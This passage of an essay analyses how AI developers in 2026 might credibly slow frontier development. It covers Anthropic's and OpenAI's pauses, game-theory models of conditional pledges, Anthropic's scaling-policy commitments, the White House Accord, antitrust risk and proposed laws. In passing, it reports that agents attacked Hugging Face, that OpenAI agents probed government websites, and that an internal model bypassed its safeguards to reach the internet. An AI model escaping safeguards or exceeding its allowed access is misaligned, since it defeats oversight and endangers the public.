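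OpenAI's leaders were also discussing a wider slowdown before Amodei published anything on pacing. On 8 September, Kahn reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, hoped the industry would slow down (*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Three days later, Siddiqui wrote that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

In his first essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI had also begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over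 the whole internet.

The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to admit evaluators. Amodei left limits on speed to an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and some of those limits would need government help to be legal. He also wanted the slowdown to be no longer than the American lead over China.

His rivals answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these replies included a date, a threshold or a promise to delay anything.

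All four companies faced the same frightening incident and the same political pressure, so the events of that Saturday don't prove that one company's example moved the others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted favourable regulation or an advantage in the election.

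President Trump removed some of that pressure. Later in September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down first and most visibly, but its own accidents had forced it to. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and let each task resume only after checking it. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the effects of the slowdown would come later.

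A second pause followed in September, which OpenAI announced hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the immediate cause was an internal model that had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

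This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). But OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had decided to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have waited about three weeks too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay in seeing what rivals are doing can be enough to make mutual restraint break down.

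Nothing suggests that other developers slowed while OpenAI was paused. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google kept updating Gemini. Releases are an imperfect guide to speed, because a company may have trained the models months earlier, but they do show that customers tired of waiting for OpenAI could switch to other companies' models.

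Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay will continue if progress by January is not good enough.

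The same essay disclosed other steps. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others to safety work. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the use of one model inside the company. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

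On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and loosen them as safety methods improve. Constantin points out that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued that without shared rules a cautious company would fall behind. They cited OpenAI's September pause, which had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not announce another.

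| Developer | What its leaders said about pace | What it did about its own pace by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported pacing in September and proposed shared limits in November | Paused some training for two weeks in summer and its most advanced training for 11 days in September, after incidents |
| Anthropic | Called for pacing in September and for legal limits in November | Kept releasing models until 9 November, then disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to one training run |
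| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's essay | Announced no pause and kept updating Gemini |
| xAI | Musk supported Amodei's essay | Announced no pause |

Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that might have been a response to a rival's restraint. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), noted that OpenAI had slowed by about the same amount that autumn. He thought Anthropic might also have become less worried about Chinese developers, because American companies had made it harder for those developers to learn from the outputs of American models. Both changes would have made a delay less risky. But Amodei had urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so Anthropic may have been responding more to OpenAI's accident than to OpenAI's pauses.

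Rivals had only days to react to Anthropic's delay between its announcement and early December. They could not have reacted sooner, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in the month the training had been due to start. The record so far fits the prediction in Gan's model that rivals hardly slow when one lab does, but it is much too short to confirm the prediction.

### How much did Anthropic's delay cost?

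Rivals can learn something about a developer's priorities from a delay only if a less careful developer would have found the delay too damaging. Amodei argues that a six-week delay is very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown agreed between countries, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments, and the training that starts in January can use what they learn. Amodei expects this work to make up some of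 the lost time, "but far from all".

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing the full six weeks would shrink its lead by almost half, while losing only three days would shrink it by about 3 per cent. Lifland's estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not about Anthropic's lead or sales, so the company's loss could be well above the lower figure. Still, Anthropic gives up less if it recovers more of the delay through research.

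The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in force the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait but has not promised to keep it.

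Some readers doubted that the delay to training had set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Sceptics had raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's pause in August. 刘 (2026) reports in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that they worried developers might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run.

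OpenAI at least had a commercial reason not to invent a pause. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18 per cent from the first quarter, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Anthropic was in a more comfortable position in November, when it had just released new models and raised a large sum from investors.

One reason to believe Anthropic is that a false account would be risky. Another commenter argued that Amodei had described the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose the company if it were secretly racing ahead. The METR team inside Anthropic might notice too. Ordinary scheduling could also explain the start date of a training run more easily than it could explain moving more than 100 people off the work that keeps the company ahead, or holding back finished models that customers would pay for.

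The staff transfers and the release pause are therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the six weeks. But rivals can't base much of their planning on any of these steps, because Anthropic did not announce beforehand what would trigger the delay, and it alone will decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin.

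## Can a pledge be written so that it changes what rivals do?

An unconditional pledge to hold failed in the prisoner's dilemma because the rival could still get 5 by racing. Suppose the developer instead pledges to hold if its rival holds and to race if its rival races. The rival can no longer get 5, because if it races, the developer races too. It gets 3 by holding and 1 by racing, so it holds. The developer also gets 3, compared with 1 if both race.

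This kind of pledge works only if the developer can see what its rival has chosen and respond in time. The table uses the same payoffs as before and compares keeping each half of the pledge with breaking it.

| Game | Developer's payoff if the rival holds | Developer's payoff if the rival races | Rival's payoff if it believes the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 for holding as pledged, 5 for racing | 1 for racing as pledged, 0 for holding | 3 for holding, 1 for racing |
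| Assurance game | 4 for holding as pledged, 3 for racing | 2 for racing as pledged, 0 for holding | 4 for holding, 2 for racing |
| Chicken | 3 for holding as pledged, 4 for racing | 0 for racing as pledged, 1 for holding | 3 for holding, 0 for racing |

### Which half of the pledge needs binding?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better to race if its rival races, so the rival can believe a warning that it will, even without a bond. A promise to hold if the rival holds is harder to keep, because the developer would get 5 by racing and only 3 by holding. A rival that expects the developer to break this promise will race, since it would get 0 by holding. A bond would make the promise credible if the developer had to forfeit more than 2 for racing while its rival held.

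The exceptions in developers' published policies mostly concern the half of a conditional pledge that rivals would believe anyway. OpenAI's policy, for example, says it may relax its safeguards if rivals are less careful, which is roughly what rivals would have guessed. They have more reason to doubt the other half, that OpenAI would keep an expensive safeguard because they had kept theirs.

The rival doesn't have to be certain that the developer will keep its promise. If it thinks the probability is *p*, holding is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1, so the rival holds if *p* is above one-third.

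In the assurance game, it is in the developer's own interest to keep both halves of a conditional pledge, holding back if the rival does and racing if the rival races. The developer therefore only has to convince the rival that it really has these payoffs. It also risks less than it would with an unconditional pledge, because if the rival races anyway, the developer races too and gets 2 instead of 0.

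In chicken, the developer would rather break both halves of the pledge. If the rival races, racing back gives the developer 0 instead of the 1 it would get by holding, so the pledge contains a true threat. A rival that expects the developer to give way will race and get 4. But a chance of retaliation may be enough to deter the rival. If it trusts the promise but thinks the developer will race back with probability *t*, racing is worth 4(1 − *t*), which is less than the 3 it gets from holding when *t* is above one-quarter. Contracts for computing power might create such a chance, but they would also make the developer's promise to hold harder to believe.

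Any conditional pledge is weaker when the developer cannot reliably tell whether its rival is racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the developer notices racing with probability *d* and races in response, but otherwise keeps holding. Racing is then worth *d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 4*d*, to the rival, while holding is worth 3, so the rival holds only if *d* is above one-half. False alarms weaken the pledge further. If the developer notices racing 60 per cent of the time, racing is worth 2.6 to the rival. If there is also a 14 per cent chance that the developer will mistake holding for racing and race in response, holding is worth only 2.58, so the rival does better by racing.

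Two developers could each pledge to hold back if the other does and still both race, because each pledge lets its maker race if the other is racing. To avoid this, one of them has to hold back first. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by Thomas Schelling, suggests making such a step less risky by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give a large sum to the Red Cross provided the other does, each is tempted to keep their own money once the other has paid. If they pay in instalments, neither risks more than one instalment to find out whether the other is honest. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research could serve as a first instalment if the company offered to lengthen it whenever its rivals matched it.

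### Rivals that would rather race

In all three games, the rival would rather both companies hold than both race. A company just behind the leaders may not share that preference, which is why Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the race is a coordination problem.

Suppose a mutual hold is worth only 1 to a company in third place, because it would be stuck there, and a mutual race is worth 2. The company will then race even if it fully believes a conditional pledge. The leader could try to make holding more attractive by letting the company catch up before both hold, as the leading firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing equilibrium. Otherwise someone would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

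It is hard to tell which companies have these preferences. Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's September essay, but Google had spent the summer trying to close a gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position might sincerely want everyone to slow down eventually but refuse to slow down while it is behind.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest thing to a conditional pledge in a current policy. It sets out what the company will do in three situations. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

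| Situation | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic will do | What a rival gains by meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | Time to catch up |
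| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Some assurance that Anthropic will not undercut it, but only if all the others qualify |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | A shorter time as the only company paying for the safeguard |

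The first commitment limits what Anthropic can lose by stopping, since it never has to give up more than its lead. But it doesn't reward rivals for restraint, because a rival meets the condition by being behind for any reason. Rivals also have an incentive to hide their progress, because Anthropic will wait only as long as it believes it is ahead. The commitment may also never apply. In November Anthropic said that, given the models it expected, it had met the threshold for automated research. But the commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

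The commitment about strong safety measures does contain the promise that matters in a prisoner's dilemma: Anthropic would delay its own models rather than take advantage of careful rivals. But it applies only if all relevant competitors qualify, so one careless developer, perhaps in China, would release Anthropic from its commitment to everybody else. If there are four such competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four do is about 41 per cent. A competitor that ensures it qualifies raises this only to 51 per cent, so it would have to adopt strong safeguards in full for roughly an even chance that Anthropic was bound to match them.

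The commitment to match a better safeguard needs only one competitor to act, so it gives each rival a more direct reason to go first. It is also the easiest for Anthropic to keep, because it covers safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, and Anthropic only has to try to match them.

Anthropic decides for itself whether any of these situations has arisen, and warns that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its judgement. Two of the commitments that could delay a model require clear or strong evidence, so the company is free to continue when the evidence is mixed. By contrast, under the 2025 rule that led to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, doubt about the model was enough to require them.

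The appendix describes no response to a competitor that races without safeguards. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay. If it then argues that its models add little to a high level of risk across the industry, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and say what it did to encourage regulation, but a careless rival loses nothing as a result. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but also hoped they would copy its risk reports and safety roadmaps.

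A narrower clause might influence rivals more. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days before using a new model in capabilities research as long as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, with an outside group such as METR judging whether they had complied. Each company would know what it had to do and what it would get in return, and carelessness by a developer outside the agreement would not automatically end it.

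### A model of commitments with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied voluntary pledges that carry a penalty only if a developer makes one and then breaks it. In their model, two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. Working safely costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while working unsafely is free and faster, at speed *s*. A developer that wins by working unsafely has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that destroys its gains.

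When *s* is 1.5, the two developers together do better by working unsafely if the risk is below about 33 per cent (1 − 1/*s*). If the risk is above about 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3*s*)), they work safely without any outside pressure. In between, they would both do better by working safely but tend to end up working unsafely. At a risk of 60 per cent, with the paper's main values for the prize and the other payoffs, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers average about 51 a round each and two unsafe ones about 31, but an unsafe developer racing a safe one averages about 61 and leaves the other with less than 1.

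In the model, each developer can offer before the race to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. The most useful strategies are conditional pledges, under which a developer works safely if the other side also commits and unsafely if it refuses. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, but it can no longer exploit a safe opponent, so its payoff is 31 instead of 61. It could have received 51, minus a deduction for making the commitment, by agreeing and keeping its word.

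The remaining case is a developer that commits and then cheats. Its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. In one example from Han and colleagues, punishment slows the cheater by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the partner by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, so the partner is now faster. In another, punishment also slows the partner by 1, so the partner stops moving and the cheater still wins.

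Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 developers copy whichever strategies did best. Commitments backed by either kind of penalty led to better outcomes for the group at every level of risk and produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone. Penalising all unsafe work, whether or not a developer had pledged to avoid it, also reduced risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

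That last result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public or the other developer, the zone in which unsafe work was beneficial would be smaller and might disappear, and the case for penalising companies that had pledged nothing would be stronger. The result about commitments is more relevant to AI developers, but it assumes that someone can detect cheating during the race and slow the cheater down. A developer can respond by racing too if a rival breaks its word, but it has few lawful ways to slow that rival.

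### Threats from states, legislators and customers

States have the most drastic means of stopping an AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and thought the great powers were already in it. To make the standoff more stable, they proposed that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

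A government's statement that it would attack a rival's AI project might be a warning in Schelling's terms, because a government that expected the project to give its rival lasting dominance could prefer to attack even without a prior commitment. But attacking would risk war with a nuclear power, and the more the government feared that war, the closer its statement would come to a threat it would rather not carry out. A demand to stop would also have the problems of compellence, because AI development is already under way, and the rival would need to believe that its data centres would be safe if it complied.

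Critics at RAND doubted that sabotage would reliably set back a determined project and warned of escalation. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that states could miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware, or attack over one that had not happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without a precise red line or perfect intelligence. But even with Anthropic's help, METR could only roughly estimate the company's research speed, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably know less. The threat is also aimed at governments, so a company cannot invoke it in a pledge against a competitor in the same country.

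Legislators can threaten companies more precisely. A legislature could announce that it will impose strict limits on the speed of AI development unless the leading developers slow down by a certain date. This would work only if the companies believed that complying would spare them. If legislators intend to regulate whatever happens, a developer may want to go as far as it can before the law takes effect. A law could avoid this problem by setting limits in advance and applying them only to developers without an approved agreement, because the exemption for complying would be part of the law.

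Customers could refuse to buy from a developer that raced past its threshold, but each would give up a better model and barely affect the developer's income. A very large buyer, such as a government, would have more influence. Some customers may instead want to punish developers for restraint. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a September antitrust suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming subscribers.

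### The White House Accord

A joint pledge could solve the problem of who goes first, since every company makes it at once. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not join the accord.

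*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

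It also had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

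With these dates, it is easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor but much harder to see whether the auditor has found anything. No signatory promises to slow down, so a rival learns little about whether it could safely slow down itself. The Accord may help a later agreement on speed mainly by providing auditors, if they can tell one company what another is doing. In the worked example, such auditors would increase *d*, the chance that someone notices a developer racing.

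The administration could still add penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has pursued companies for deceiving customers with privacy policy promises they broke. It might do the same over a broken safety pledge, though vague wording would make such a case difficult.

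### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agreed to delay new models, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit supply, whatever their reasons. Even a company that expected to win in court might stay out of the agreement to avoid the cost and publicity of a lawsuit. It also could not count on a court to enforce the agreement against a company that broke it.

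A conditional pledge may carry more legal risk than an unconditional one, even if nobody replies to it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon booklets. On a call with investors, Valassis had in effect said that it would stop its price war if its rival also stopped, and would resume it otherwise. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although it did not allege that the rival had accepted. Safety is a better reason for restraint than higher prices, but a pledge to hold back only if rivals do has the same structure. A developer that announces what it will do regardless of its rivals faces less legal risk, but gives them less reason to respond.

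AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and the exemption at the same time. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines, so he is helping the companies make joint promises about audits even though he doubts their motives for seeking a coordinated slowdown.

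Critics of the industry shared his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks that would not need it. A small group of companies could use a slowdown to protect its lead, especially if it also set the terms for newcomers.

The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. One long-established option is to ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before carrying it out. Sharing research on safeguards is probably easier to defend than delaying products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to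 its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities are ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection. Until a court or regulator answers that question, a company's lawyers have reason to advise against the kind of pledge most likely to influence a rival.

### A rule for every developer

A law could slow all the companies in a country without requiring them to agree with each other. It would also bind a company that preferred to race, which no conditional pledge can do. In Gan's model, a common speed limit reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint did.

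Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
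- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal training matters most for rivals that keep their best models to themselves, because a rule that covered only releases would let them continue the race in private. The speed limits would face the same measurement problems as Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress, because an evaluator can look at when staff first used a model for a certain purpose, but someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

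Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. He would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only in narrow areas that federal law already covers, and he thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

The proposal also shows what Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too, including a much longer wait than its own 14 days. Supporting such a law resembles making a conditional promise, but rivals need not trust Anthropic to keep it, because the law would apply to Anthropic as well. They do have to trust Anthropic to keep supporting the bill when the details are inconvenient.

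An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would combine it with stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would itself slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. They call their proposals tentative. Their argument is strongest while Chinese developers depend on American work, and a slowdown would give those developers a reason to depend on it less.

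Amodei told readers not to rely on self-regulation alone, since "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if the others were careful. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Two academics who spoke to Stanton disagreed about what would follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed, and thought a bipartisan override, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might be willing to cooperate.
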